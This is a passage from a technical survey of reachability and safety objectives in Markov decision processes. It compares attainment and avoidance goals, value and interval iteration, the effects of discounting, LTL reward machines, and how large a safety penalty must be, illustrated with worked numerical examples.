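E[u(S_n)] = u(s) for every n

In the event states u is 1, and elsewhere it is at least 0. The average of u is therefore at least the probability that the event has already occurred:

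P(τ ≤ n) ≤ E[u(S_n)] = u(s)

This holds for every n, so P(τ < ∞) ≤ u(s). No policy can make this probability less than u(s), so it equals u(s) under this policy.

Li and colleagues derive the result from a lemma that gives each state a non-negative number, with 1 at the event. If each state's number is at least the average of the next state's number under some policy, that number is an upper bound on the probability of reaching the event from that state under that policy. An engineer can also use the lemma to support a claim that a controller fails with probability at most 5%, by supplying one number per state, with no more than 0.05 at the start. A reviewer then needs to check only one inequality per state.

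The same calculation for attainment leaves a remainder. Let v(s) be the highest probability of the event from s, and suppose that the agent always takes a value-preserving action. Then

v(s) = P(τ ≤ n) + E[v(S_n), counted only if the event has not yet occurred]

The second term is the part of the value that the agent has not yet turned into an occurrence of the event. The policy is optimal only if this term shrinks to zero as n grows. In the start state with "gamble" and "wait", both actions preserve the value of 0.2, so the agent can wait any finite number of steps before gambling and lose nothing. If it always waits, however, the second term stays at 0.2 and the event never happens.

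An attainment agent must therefore make progress as well as preserve the value. In a finite process, it makes enough progress if its fixed choice of actions leaves some chance of reaching the event from every state with a positive value. There are then a number of steps N and a probability ε > 0 such that, from any of these states, the event occurs within N steps with probability at least ε. After kN steps, the remainder is at most (1 − ε)^k, which tends to zero as k grows.

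We can build such a policy by working backwards from the event. The first round covers the states where some value-preserving action can lead directly to the event, and the policy takes that action there. The second round does the same for the states where some value-preserving action can lead to a state from the first round, and so on. In the example, the first round assigns "gamble" to the start state.

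The checks for the two objectives are reliable in opposite cases.

| What the analyst knows about a policy | Attainment | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| It always takes a value-preserving action | It may wait forever | It is optimal |
| No single change of action improves on its own values | It is optimal | It may be the worst policy |

A cost on every step stops an attainment agent from idling. If the cost is 1, each wait adds 1 to the total, so waiting no longer preserves the value. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that, in the cost problems it studies, the equation has a single solution because every cost is positive. A discount factor below 1 has a similar effect, but both remedies change the objective.

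### Computing the values from below and from above

In the previous section, value iteration started from 0 everywhere outside the target. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) confirms that this converges to the correct value for both the highest and the lowest probability of an event. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a version that instead starts with 0 in a sink from which the target cannot be reached and 1 everywhere else. After n rounds of maximising, a state's value is the highest probability of avoiding the sink for n steps. This is an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target, because it counts every undecided trajectory as a success.

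The start state with "gamble" and "wait" shows when each direction fails.

| Quantity | True value | Iteration from 0 | Iteration from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the event | 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0.2, … | 1, 1, 1, … |
| Lowest probability of the event | 0 | 0, 0, 0, … | 1, 0.2, 0.2, … |
| Highest probability of avoiding it | 1 | 0, 0.8, 0.8, … | 1, 1, 1, … |

An upper bound is useful because an analyst who iterates only from below can stop far too early. Suppose a state has only one action, which leads to the event with probability 0.001 and otherwise back to the same state. The event eventually occurs with probability 1. But if the analyst starts from 0 and stops as soon as a round changes the estimate by less than 0.001, the iteration ends after two rounds with an estimate of about 0.002.

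Interval iteration runs both versions side by side. According to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), it can stop once the two bounds are less than 2ε apart in every state, because their midpoint is then within ε of the true value. In the example, with ε = 0.001, this takes 6,212 rounds instead of two.

The method works only if both bounds converge to the same number. They may not if the model has an end component, which *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) defines, in effect, as a set of states where the agent can stay forever while returning to each of them again and again. The start state with its "wait" action is a single-state end component. In a small model from *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), such loops allow the equation to hold with any number above 0.5 at the initial state. According to that paper, removing end components is optional for ordinary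 value iteration from below but required for interval iteration when computing the highest probability of an event.

The right way to remove them depends on the objective. For attainment, the analyst shrinks each end component to a single state and keeps only the actions that lead out of it. This doesn't change any value, because an agent inside the component can move between any two of its states with certainty and use the best exit. If there is no exit and the event is not inside, the analyst merges the component into the sink. In the example, "wait" disappears, the equation becomes v = 0.2, and both iterations agree.

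For avoidance, shrinking the component and dropping "wait" would be a mistake, because waiting keeps the agent safe. The analyst instead finds the refuges, the states from which the agent can avoid the event with certainty, and sets their probability of the event to 0. Li and colleagues find them by elimination. The first round removes every state where every action has some chance of leading to the event. Each later round removes every state where every action has some chance of leading to the event or to a removed state. When a round removes no states, those that remain are the refuges.

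With "gamble" and "wait", the first round removes nothing, so the start state is a refuge. In the original running example, the first 19 rounds remove the corridor cells from last to first and the twentieth removes the start state, leaving only the safe state. Li and colleagues prove that the equation has a unique solution once the refuges have the value 0. They then use policy iteration, which computes a policy's values, improves its actions and repeats. Each evaluation solves one system of equations, which has 20 unknowns in the running example (22 states minus the event and the safe state). The older method they compare it with solves three systems with 22 unknowns each.

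Another option is to keep the model and correct the upper bound. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) does this for games in which two players choose their actions at the same time. It lowers the bound inside a component to the value of the best exit, which is from 1 to 0.2 in the example. The paper attributes all the complications to overestimates inside end components, which ignore what happens outside those components. Because a small error can make a bound wrong, *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) provides an implementation with a machine-checked proof for both the highest and the lowest probability.

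The asymmetry also appears in linear programming, which *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* uses for its polynomial-time result. For attainment, the program minimises the sum of all v(s), subject to v = 1 at the event, v ≥ 0 elsewhere, and v(s) at least as large as the average one step ahead for every action. Minimising the sum selects the least solution. For avoidance, the program maximises the sum of all u(s), subject to u(s) being at most the average one step ahead for every action. When the actions are "gamble" and "wait", the constraints are u ≤ 0.2 and u ≤ u, so the program returns 0.2 instead of the correct value, 0, unless the analyst first sets the refuges to 0.

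### Optimal policies without memory

*Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* points out that, in a finite process, a single policy that never randomises and needs no memory can be optimal from every starting state. By the arguments above, an avoidance agent can obtain such a policy by fixing any value-preserving action in each state, and an attainment agent can obtain one by fixing the actions found by working backwards from the event.

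Batz and colleagues prove that, even with infinitely many states, some memoryless policy always achieves the lowest expected reward if there are finitely many actions and each has finitely many possible outcomes. However, there may be no policy that achieves the highest expected reward. In their counterexample, the agent moves along an endless row of states and can stop at any time to collect a reward that grows with each move. The agent could always get more by stopping later, but it gets nothing if it never stops.

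An optimal avoidance policy can exist even when there is no optimal attainment policy. Suppose an agent that waits n steps and then acts brings the event about with probability n/(n + 1). An agent rewarded for attaining the event can get as close to probability 1 as it likes by waiting longer, but no policy reaches 1, and waiting forever gives 0. An agent rewarded for avoiding the event in the same environment has an optimal policy, which is to wait forever.

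### Long but finite horizons

Many tasks end, often at a time the designer doesn't know in advance. For a known horizon, backward induction always finds an optimal policy by working from the last step to the first, but that policy may depend on how many steps remain. In the running example, an attainment agent at the start state should take the corridor if at least 20 steps remain and gamble otherwise. In general, no policy is optimal for every horizon.

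*Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* therefore compares policies on all sufficiently long horizons. For attainment, one policy overtakes another if, from some horizon onwards, it has a strictly higher probability of having reached the target. For avoidance, the probability has to be strictly lower. In the running example, the corridor overtakes the gamble for attainment from step 20, and the gamble overtakes the corridor for avoidance. But a policy that is optimal without a deadline overtakes every policy that isn't, so the comparison adds information only when policies tie without a deadline.

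The paper's first example has such a tie. With the numbers the paper suggests, one action, which we'll call "steady", has a 0.11 chance of reaching the target at every step. The other, "sprint", has a 0.5 chance at the first step and a 0.1 chance at every later one. Both eventually reach the target with certainty, so the gap is zero and neither objective distinguishes them without a deadline.

Sprint takes 6 steps on average, against 9.1 for steady, and it also earns more under a discounted reward when the discount factor is close to 1. Yet from step 53 onwards, steady is more likely to have reached the target, because the chance of still not having reached it after n steps is 0.89ⁿ for steady and 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ for sprint. Few designers would want an agent to choose steady for this reason, since its lead in probability is never more than 0.0001, whereas sprint leads by 0.39 after the first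 step.

If the target is something to avoid, the preference reverses and sprint overtakes steady. An avoidance agent judged by this standard therefore accepts an even chance of the event at the first step in return for a slightly lower risk at each later step. This choice shortens the average time before the event from 9.1 steps to 6.

Sometimes every policy is overtaken by some other policy. In the paper's second example, an ordinary action reaches the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. A special action reaches it with probability 3/4, but if it fails, the next step has no chance of success and every later step has a chance of 1/2 again. The special action therefore puts the agent ahead for exactly one step, after which it is level with an agent that took only ordinary actions. Policies that never randomise all end up level on long horizons. A policy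 that tosses a coin at every step to choose between the actions overtakes them all, because at any horizon there is some chance that it has just used the special action. A policy that uses the special action more rarely overtakes the coin-tosser, because it is more likely to still have the action available at a late step. For any frequency of use, some lower frequency does better, but a policy that never uses the special action is only level with the policies that never randomise.

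The paper proves that if the transition probabilities are drawn from a continuous distribution that makes every transition possible, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state overtakes every other policy that depends only on the current state, so examples of this kind are exceptional. Under each such policy, the probability that the event has not yet occurred shrinks in the long run by a constant factor per step, as with the 0.89 and 0.9 above. This factor is the second-largest eigenvalue of the policy's transition matrix. The attainment agent needs the policy with the smallest factor. The result also holds for avoidance, where the agent needs the largest. When the paper appeared in 2019, it was not known whether policies with memory could do better.

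The assumption that every transition is possible is strong. It gives the agent some chance of entering the event states at each step whatever it does, so the event eventually happens under every policy and the probability gap is zero. The theorem therefore ranks policies only by how soon the event happens.

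## What does discounting do to each objective?

With a discount factor γ below 1, a first-visit reward of 1 no longer measures the probability of the event. A run that first reaches the event at step τ earns γ^τ, and a run that never reaches it earns 0. The expected return of a policy is therefore

E[γ^τ] = P(τ = 0) + γP(τ = 1) + γ²P(τ = 2) + …

The discounted return depends on when the event happens as well as whether it happens. An attainment agent tries to reach the event sooner, because an early event earns more than a late one. An avoidance agent, whose expected return is −E[γ^τ], tries to delay it. A designer may want both effects, since it is usually better to dock sooner and to fall later. But an attainment agent also accepts a lower probability of reaching the event in exchange for reaching it sooner, and an avoidance agent accepts a higher probability of the event in exchange for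 delaying it.

### The running example at a discount factor of 0.9

The gamble reaches the event at step 1 with probability 0.2, so E[γ^τ] is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The corridor reaches it at step 20 for certain, which gives 0.9²⁰, or about 0.122. The attainment agent therefore gambles, giving up certain success for a 20% chance. The avoidance agent compares −0.18 with −0.122 and takes the corridor, which makes the event certain, although the gamble would have avoided it with probability 0.8.

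Both agents choose correctly when γ²⁰ > 0.2γ, which requires γ to exceed 0.2^(1/19), or about 0.919. This threshold rises if the corridor gets longer or the two probabilities get closer.

| Steps to the event in the corridor | Threshold if the gamble's probability is 0.2 | Threshold if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.919 | 0.9945 |
| 200 | 0.992 | 0.9995 |
| 2,000 | 0.9992 | 0.99995 |

A discount factor of 0.99 is too low in five of these six cases.

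Discounting has the same effect as ending the run with probability 1 − γ before each step. The run then lasts at least n steps with probability γⁿ, so E[γ^τ] is the undiscounted probability that the event occurs before the run ends. At γ = 0.9, a run has only a 12% chance of lasting long enough to get through the corridor. The avoidance agent takes the corridor because the run would probably end before the event occurs.

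Discounting can lead the avoidance agent to accept a much higher probability of the event if the delay is long enough. With γ = 0.99, it prefers that the event happen for certain at step 460 over a 1% chance that it happens at step 1 and a 99% chance that it never happens.

### Constructions that become equivalent

Discounting makes several rewards that otherwise differ rank policies in the same way. Suppose the event state is absorbing and every run that never reaches it continues forever. A reward of 1 per step spent in the event state then gives a return of γ^τ/(1 − γ), which is always finite, whereas the undiscounted return can be infinite. The corridor is worth 1.22 and the gamble 1.8, ten times their first-visit values. A reward of 1 for every step before the event gives (1 − γ^τ)/(1 − γ), which falls as γ^τ rises, so it ranks policies exactly as a first-visit penalty does.

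Suppose the pole-balancing task has no time limit. One of the two controllers drops the pole at step 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise balances it forever, and the other always drops it at step 400. At γ = 0.99, the single penalty gives the first controller an expected discounted return of −0.27 and the second −0.018. The controller that always fails therefore ranks higher, unless γ is above about 0.997.

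### What discounting is good for

Discounting stops an attainment agent from waiting forever. Take the start state with the actions "gamble" and "wait". If v is its best discounted value, then

v = max(γv, 0.2γ)

At γ = 0.9, the only solution for reaching is 0.18. Each wait multiplies the value of a later gamble by 0.9, so the agent gambles at once. Avoidance also has a single solution, 0, and the agent correctly waits forever. The analyst no longer has to look for end components or refuges first.

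Discounting can create a best policy where none existed. In the earlier example where waiting n steps and then acting brought about the event with probability n/(n + 1), an attainment agent with γ = 0.9 should wait exactly three steps, but this gives it only a 75% chance of success.

### Why no discounted reward works for every environment

The threshold of 0.919 comes from known transition probabilities, which a learning agent starts without. Alur and colleagues ask whether a designer could write a discounted reward that works whatever the probabilities are. The designer knows the states, the actions, the start state and which states count as the event. A translation from event to reward preserves optimality if, for all transition probabilities, every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of the event. Their first theorem shows that no translation to a discounted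 reward preserves optimality for attainment.

The proof uses four states and two actions. The "direct" action leads to the event with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. The "detour" action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the event with probability q at each step. Suppose the designer has fixed a reward and a discount factor that always work.

1. Set p = 1 and q = 0. The direct action now always reaches the event and the detour never does, so the direct action must have the higher return, by some amount ε.
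2. Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. All the rewards from step t onwards then add at most γ^t/(1 − γ). Choose t large enough to make this no more than ε/2, so that late rewards cannot close the gap.
3. Raise q slightly above 0, but keep it so small that the agent is almost certainly still in the waiting room after t steps. The early rewards on the detour are almost always the same as before, so the direct action still has the higher return.
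4. Lower p slightly below 1, by so little that the direct action stays ahead.
5. The agent now leaves the waiting room sooner or later, so the detour reaches the event with probability 1. The direct action reaches it with probability p, which is less than 1, yet the reward still favours it.

This contradicts the assumption that the reward always works. The proof doesn't limit what the reward can depend on, so it also rules out rewards that use the agent's entire history. Alur and colleagues add that a small change to the proof covers avoidance. The same four states are enough. In step 1 the detour must now have the higher return, and it still does after step 4, even though it then makes the event certain and the direct action does not.

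With a first-visit reward, γ = 0.99, p = 0.9 and q = 0.001, the direct action is worth 0.891 and the detour 0.089. The detour is worth more only when γ exceeds about 0.99989, and this threshold approaches 1 as q approaches 0. Since the designer doesn't know q, they can't choose a γ below 1 that is sure to make the detour worth more.

Even when the designer knows the probabilities, a suitable reward may not exist. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards that depend only on the current step, in environments that the designer knows completely. One kind of task in the paper is a set of acceptable policies. In the strict version, the reward must make all the acceptable policies equally good and every other policy worse. The paper proves that no such reward exists for some sets.

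An attainment objective can produce a set of this kind. Suppose there are two rooms, each with one door to the event and one to the other room, and a coin toss decides where the agent starts. Four deterministic policies depend only on the current room. Three of them always reach the event, and the fourth moves between the rooms forever. For all three successful policies to be optimal, both doors must be optimal in both rooms. With discounting, any combination of optimal actions is an optimal policy, so the fourth policy is optimal too. Abel and colleagues give a two-state example with the same pattern.

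The discounted first-visit reward meets their looser standard, which only requires every acceptable policy to rank above every unacceptable one. It ranks all three good policies above the fourth, though it ranks the one that always leaves for the event at once highest. Meeting this standard is enough for a designer who needs one policy that works. Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward for a known environment or determine that none exists.

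### Small errors in the model

If a reward alone is not enough, the designer might also change the environment, for example by adding memory or a random chance of ending the run. Alur and colleagues allow such changes if a learner can simulate the new environment using the old one, without knowing the transition probabilities and taking at most one step in the old environment for each step in the new one. They show that such changes do not help a designer who needs guarantees for nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

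Undiscounted objectives can be extremely sensitive to small errors in the model. Suppose an avoidance agent can "stay" where it is, which is safe, or "leave", which always leads to the event. In an engineer's slightly wrong model, staying leads to the event with probability 0.000001 per step, and leaving leads to permanent safety with the same probability. An agent that stays forever in this model is certain to reach the event eventually, so the model's best policy is to leave at once. In the real environment, that policy always leads to the event.

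A discounted agent would not make this mistake. With γ = 0.99 and a first-visit penalty, staying forever is worth about −0.0001 in the faulty model, and leaving is worth about −0.99. Discounting gives little weight to distant failures, which is harmful when the failures are real but helpful when they come from errors in the model.

Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model is always close to optimal in the real environment. Discounted rewards are robust, while attainment and avoidance are not. Alur and colleagues also call a reduction robust if policies close enough to optimal in the new problem are close to optimal in the original one.

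No robust reduction of the permitted kind turns avoidance into a discounted reward. The faulty model and the real environment have the same states, actions and event, so the designer must make the same changes to both. The two altered environments then differ only slightly. Because discounted rewards are robust, the best policy for the altered model is nearly optimal in the altered real environment. A robust reduction would translate that policy into one that is optimal in the faulty model and nearly optimal in reality, but no such policy exists. The argument extends to reductions in which each step in the altered environment takes any bounded number of steps in the original. Alur and colleagues leave the unbounded case open. The same sensitivity to small model errors also rules out some guarantees about how much data a learner needs.

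### Averaging instead of discounting

A limit-average reward is the limit of the average reward per step as a run gets longer. Alur and colleagues prove that it can express both objectives exactly. A memory variable records whether the event has happened. For attainment, the agent receives 0 on every step before the event and 1 on every step after it. For avoidance, it receives 1 before the event and 0 after it.

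In the running example, the average expected attainment reward over the first 100 steps is 0.8 for the corridor and 0.198 for the gamble. Over 10,000 steps, the averages are 0.998 and just under 0.2. As the run gets longer, they approach 1 and 0.2, the probabilities of the event, because any finite delay takes up a smaller share of the run. The average approaches the probability of the event under every policy and for all transition probabilities.

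But a delay of a million steps does not lower the average, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to act sooner. Because the average equals an objective that is not robust, it is also just as sensitive to small errors in the model.

Averages are harder to use when the goal is to make something happen infinitely often. Designers can write this goal in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Suppose a robot must keep returning to its dock forever. Alur and colleagues consider reward machines whose only input is whether the robot is at the dock. Any such machine has to give constant docking a higher average than never docking, but it gives certain patterns of very rare docking almost the same average as never docking. An agent may therefore prefer a policy with a 99% chance of staying docked forever and a 1% chance of never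 docking to one that satisfies the goal with certainty by returning at long intervals.

They left open whether a machine designed for the particular states and actions could do better. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that it can, for all LTL goals and the wider class of omega-regular goals.

They first show that the machine's memory is necessary. In their example, a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. At its starting point it can either stay put or drive to the station, from which it always returns. A successful car eventually stays put forever, so its long-run average reward is the reward for staying put, the same as for a car that never visits the station. So without memory, no reward can favour the successful car over the one that never goes, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

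Like the earlier reduction for omega-regular properties, the construction by Le and colleagues relies on regions where the agent can stay forever while satisfying the goal. The machine selects one action for each state in such a region, so that an agent following these actions keeps satisfying the goal. It gives a reward of 1 for each step while the agent follows them, and the rewards stop if the agent deviates. If the machine instead rewarded every step in the region, the agent could collect the full reward without satisfying the goal. For example, if the goal is to visit one of a region's two states infinitely often, the agent could loop in the other one.

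This requires knowing which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. If that isn't known, the machine records every transition seen so far and recalculates the regions from them. An agent that has lost its rewards can regain them after discovering a new transition. The average reward of any policy is then at most its probability of satisfying the goal, and for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least as high as the first policy's probability. The best average reward therefore equals the best probability, and a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best probability. This doesn't conflict with the result on robust reductions, which applies only when the new objective is robust to errors in the model.

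The record makes the machine very large. The petrol example has two places, three memory values for the goal and two actions, which gives 72 conceivable transitions and 2⁷² conceivable records, although almost none of those records can occur. If the designer already knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs at most one more memory value than the goal.

### Raising the discount factor towards 1

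The simplest repair is to use a discount factor close to 1. When γ is close to 1, γ^τ is approximately 1 − (1 − γ)τ for any given finite τ, so

E[γ^τ] ≈ P(τ < ∞) − (1 − γ) × E[τ, counted only if the event occurs]

Both agents compare policies by the probability of the event first and use time only to break ties. An attainment agent picks the fastest of the policies with the highest probability, and an avoidance agent picks the slowest of those with the lowest. In the earlier "sprint" and "steady" example, the attainment agent therefore chooses "sprint" and the avoidance agent chooses "steady", the opposite of their choices in the long-horizon comparison.

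In any finite environment whose state the agent can see, some policy is optimal for every γ above a certain threshold. Such a policy, called Blackwell optimal, is also optimal for the limit-average reward. The threshold depends on the unknown probabilities, but Le and colleagues show that a learner doesn't need to know it if it solves a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the permitted error is 1/k and the permitted probability of failure is 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every policy the algorithm returns is optimal for the average reward.

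In the running example, the discount factor is still just below the threshold in round 12 and reaches 0.923 in round 13. From then on, any successful round that returns a deterministic policy must return the corridor. This settled another question that Alur and colleagues had left open, whether a learner can approach optimal behaviour for LTL goals in the limit. But the learner never finds out that it has passed the last bad round, and no bound on the number of rounds holds for every environment.

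High discount factors also slow down the computation. Each round of value iteration is guaranteed to reduce the largest error to at most γ times its previous value. Reducing the error to a thousandth of its initial value therefore takes at most 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and at most 6,905 at γ = 0.999.

A discounted reach-avoid objective favors reaching the target sooner but doesn't favor postponing failure. Delgrange and colleagues give a run γ^τ if it reaches the target at step τ without entering a bad state, and 0 otherwise. As γ tends to 1, the expected value also tends to the undiscounted probability. A run that enters a bad state before the target earns 0 no matter when that happens, so the agent gains nothing by delaying it. But the agent may still accept a higher risk of entering a bad state to reach the target sooner.

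### Discounting only in some states

Another repair lets the discount factor depend on the state. In *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, Xuan and Wang (2024) study a widely used version for goals that require certain good states to occur infinitely often. Designers can put any LTL goal in this form by adding memory. The agent receives 1 − β in each good state and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor is β in the good states and γ in the others.

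If γ = 1, a run that visits good states forever has a return of

(1 − β)(1 + β + β² + …) = 1

A run with only k visits has a return of 1 − β^k, which tends to 0 as β tends to 1. For attainment, the designer can make the event state absorbing and treat it as the only good state. Every run then earns 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The corridor has a value of 1 and the gamble 0.2 even when β is 0.9, because discounting starts only after the event. The theorem by Alur and colleagues does not rule this out, because it applies only when every discount factor is below 1.

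For avoidance, if the good states are all those outside the event, the return is 1 − β^τ, so the agent ranks policies as it would with an ordinary discounted penalty. At β = 0.9, the corridor is worth 0.878 and the gamble 0.82, so the avoidance agent chooses the corridor, the same mistake as before. The designer should instead reverse the sign of the attainment reward, giving a penalty of 1 − β per step in the absorbing event state, with no discounting elsewhere.

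When γ is 1, the Bellman equation can again have multiple solutions. Xuan and Wang prove that, for a fixed policy, repeated updates starting from 0 still converge to the correct value. States from which the agent can never reach a good state keep the value 0. From every other state, the agent has some chance of reaching a discounted state within a limited number of steps, so the error shrinks over several updates, though not necessarily at every one.

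Their bound on the error can be extremely pessimistic. For the gamble with β = 0.9, it guarantees a thousandfold reduction only after more than 10¹⁷ updates, because it uses the smallest transition probability raised to the 20th power. The error at the start state falls that much in 67 updates. The result also applies to evaluating a given policy, not to choosing one. With no discounting before the event, an attainment agent that only preserves its value may again wait forever.

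For goals that concern infinitely many visits, β must also be high enough. Suppose one policy visits a good state exactly five times, and another visits it forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise never visits it. With γ = 1 and β = 0.5, the first has value 0.969 and the second 0.9, so the agent picks the policy that never achieves the goal. It prefers the second policy only if β exceeds 0.631. Alur and colleagues note that the known guarantees for such methods all hold only above a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities.

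If every discount factor is below 1, a designer can replace them with a single factor. Alur and colleagues use the largest factor and let the run end at random in states with a smaller one. With factors of 0.9 and 0.99, for example, each step from a 0.9 state ends the run with probability 1 − 0.9/0.99, or about 0.091, and the rewards there are multiplied by 1.1. Every policy keeps its value. Standard algorithms can therefore handle the new problem, but it represents the event no better than the original problem does.

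### Safety when the agent cannot see the state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), several states may give the agent the same observation. For example, a robot might see only the colour of the floor. In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) look for a policy that avoids a bad event with a probability above a given threshold. No algorithm can solve this problem in every case. Practical sampling-based planners usually maximise discounted rewards, so they translate the safety goal into a discounted first-visit penalty.

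For any fixed policy, the translation is accurate in the limit:

P(no event) = limit, as γ → 1, of (1 − E[γ^τ])

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that discounted rewards can approximate safety to any desired accuracy, and cite the theorem by Alur and colleagues as the reason an exact representation is impossible. Their approximation result appears to mean that a single discount factor works for every policy, but the proof chooses the discount factor for one policy at a time.

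In general, no single discount factor guarantees that a policy with a high discounted safety score is likely to avoid the event. Suppose the agent can wait safely for any length of time before walking into danger. At γ = 0.99, a policy that walks into danger at step 230 has a discounted safety score just above 0.9, although its probability of avoiding the event is 0. At γ = 0.999, a policy that waits until step 2,302 gets about the same score. Raising the discount factor only lengthens the wait needed to reach a given score. A planner maximizing the discounted score would still prefer to wait forever in this simple case.

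The method in the paper therefore includes a separate check. It queries a planner for the action to take after various histories and builds a finite-memory controller from the outputs. A model checker then calculates the controller's undiscounted probability of avoiding the event. If this is too low, the checker returns examples of failing runs, which the method uses to query the planner further. The paper proves that if any policy exceeds the threshold, some finite-memory policy does too, so restricting the search to finite memory doesn't rule out a solution when one exists.

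In the paper's example, a robot on a grid observes only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, and the robot must stay out of danger with probability above 0.7. The first controller keeps moving right. The checker finds that four successful moves in a row, which have probability about 0.66, take the robot off the grid. After further queries to the planner, the method produces a controller with four memory values that moves right three times and then goes up and down between safe cells. This controller is safe if all three moves right succeed, which happens with probability 0.729, so it passes the check.

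## How can avoiding one event be combined with pursuing something else?

An agent whose only objective is to avoid an event may do nothing useful. For example, a robot that must never fall down the stairs can succeed by staying in its dock forever. Designers therefore usually combine avoidance with another task.

Suppose the event in the running example is harmful and the agent receives a reward of 4 as soon as it chooses the corridor. Let R(π) be the expected task reward under a policy π, and P(π) the probability of the event. The table compares four ways of combining R(π) and P(π), without discounting.

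| Way of combining | The agent's objective | Choice in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | Maximise R(π) − wP(π) | Corridor if w is below 5, gamble if it is above 5 |
| Probability constraint | Maximise R(π) subject to P(π) ≤ c | If c = 0.5, the corridor with probability 0.375 |
| Strict priority | Minimise P(π), then use R(π) to break ties | Gamble |
| Reach-avoid | Maximise the probability of reaching a target before the event | Gamble, if the target is the safe state |

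### How large does a penalty have to be?

With a first-visit penalty of w, the corridor is worth 4 − w and the gamble −0.2w. The agent gambles when

−0.2w > 4 − w, which means w > 4/0.8 = 5

The 4 is the task reward that the agent gives up by gambling, and the 0.8 is the resulting reduction in the probability of the event. The same calculation works for any two policies. A safer policy σ beats a riskier but better-paid policy π when

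w > (R(π) − R(σ)) / (P(π) − P(σ))

If there are more than two policies, the analyst has to compare the safest one with each of the others. Suppose the running example has a third action, "ledge", which gives a reward of 3 and leads to the event with probability 0.6. The agent now takes the corridor when w is below 2.5, the ledge when w is between 2.5 and 7.5, and the gamble when w is above 7.5. A penalty of 6 still rules out the corridor, but it no longer makes the agent as safe as possible, because the agent takes the ledge instead of the gamble.

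In a finite problem where every run ends, some penalty is always large enough to make avoiding the event take priority over other rewards. The penalty is itself a reward, so the analyst needs to compare only the finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone. The analyst can take the safest of these with the highest expected reward before the penalty, compute its threshold against each riskier policy, and use any penalty above the largest threshold.

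But no single penalty is large enough for all problems, because the threshold has no upper limit. If the gamble led to the event with probability 0.99 instead of 0.2, the agent would give up the same 4 in task reward to reduce the probability by only 0.01, and the threshold would be 400. The threshold also rises with the corridor's reward. If that reward is raised to 10, the threshold becomes 12.5, and an agent with a penalty of 6 goes back to the corridor. With that penalty, the agent accepts 10 percentage points of extra risk for any task reward above 0.6.

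### A penalty for every task reward

A designer may want one penalty that works in a given environment whatever the task. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive one for undiscounted problems in which every run ends either in a safe goal or in an unsafe state. Their "Minmax penalty" depends on three quantities:

- the range of the task rewards at each step, from R_min to R_max
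- the diameter D, which is the longest average time to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish
- the controllability C, which measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For each pair of policies, the analyst finds the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest of these differences.

The size of the penalty is

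(R_max − R_min) × D / C

or −R_min if that is larger. This is the earlier threshold with worst-case numbers. By taking more risk, an agent can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D in task reward, and in some state it raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least C.

In the running example, the rewards range from 0 to 4, D is 20 and C is 0.8, so the formula gives 100. This is 20 times the true threshold because the formula also has to cover a task that gives a reward of 4 on every step of the corridor, for which the threshold would be 80/0.8 = 100.

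The paper also claims that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for every task reward. The running example contradicts this, since a penalty of 6 is enough there. The paper's result implies only that a smaller penalty may fail for some task rewards in the range. The range also has to include 0. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the agent can either enter an unsafe state at once or walk 20 steps to the goal. With R_min and R_max both equal to −1, the formula gives a penalty of 1, but the agent needs a penalty above 20 to choose the walk. With a range from −1 to 0, the formula gives 20.

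The paper's example has four states, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The unsafe state is one step from the start and the goal is two steps away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for an ordinary step, the agent goes there because that ends the run sooner. When actions always work as intended, a penalty above 2 for entering the unsafe state makes the agent go to the goal instead. If the actions at the start have the opposite effect with probability 0.4, the diameter is still 2 but the controllability falls from 1 to 0.2, so the Minmax penalty rises to 10. At probability 0.5, the agent's choice makes no difference to its safety, so no penalty can make it safer.

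Computing D and C requires knowledge of every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty while it learns. The agent records the highest and lowest rewards it has received and the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state. When it enters an unsafe state, it receives a penalty equal to the difference between the highest and lowest value estimates, or the lowest reward if that is worse. This estimate leaves out C, which is 1 if the environment is deterministic and the agent can reach a safe goal. If the environment is random, accidents lower the value estimates, which slowly increases the penalty. The agent has to enter unsafe states to learn from the penalty, so the method does not keep it safe during training.

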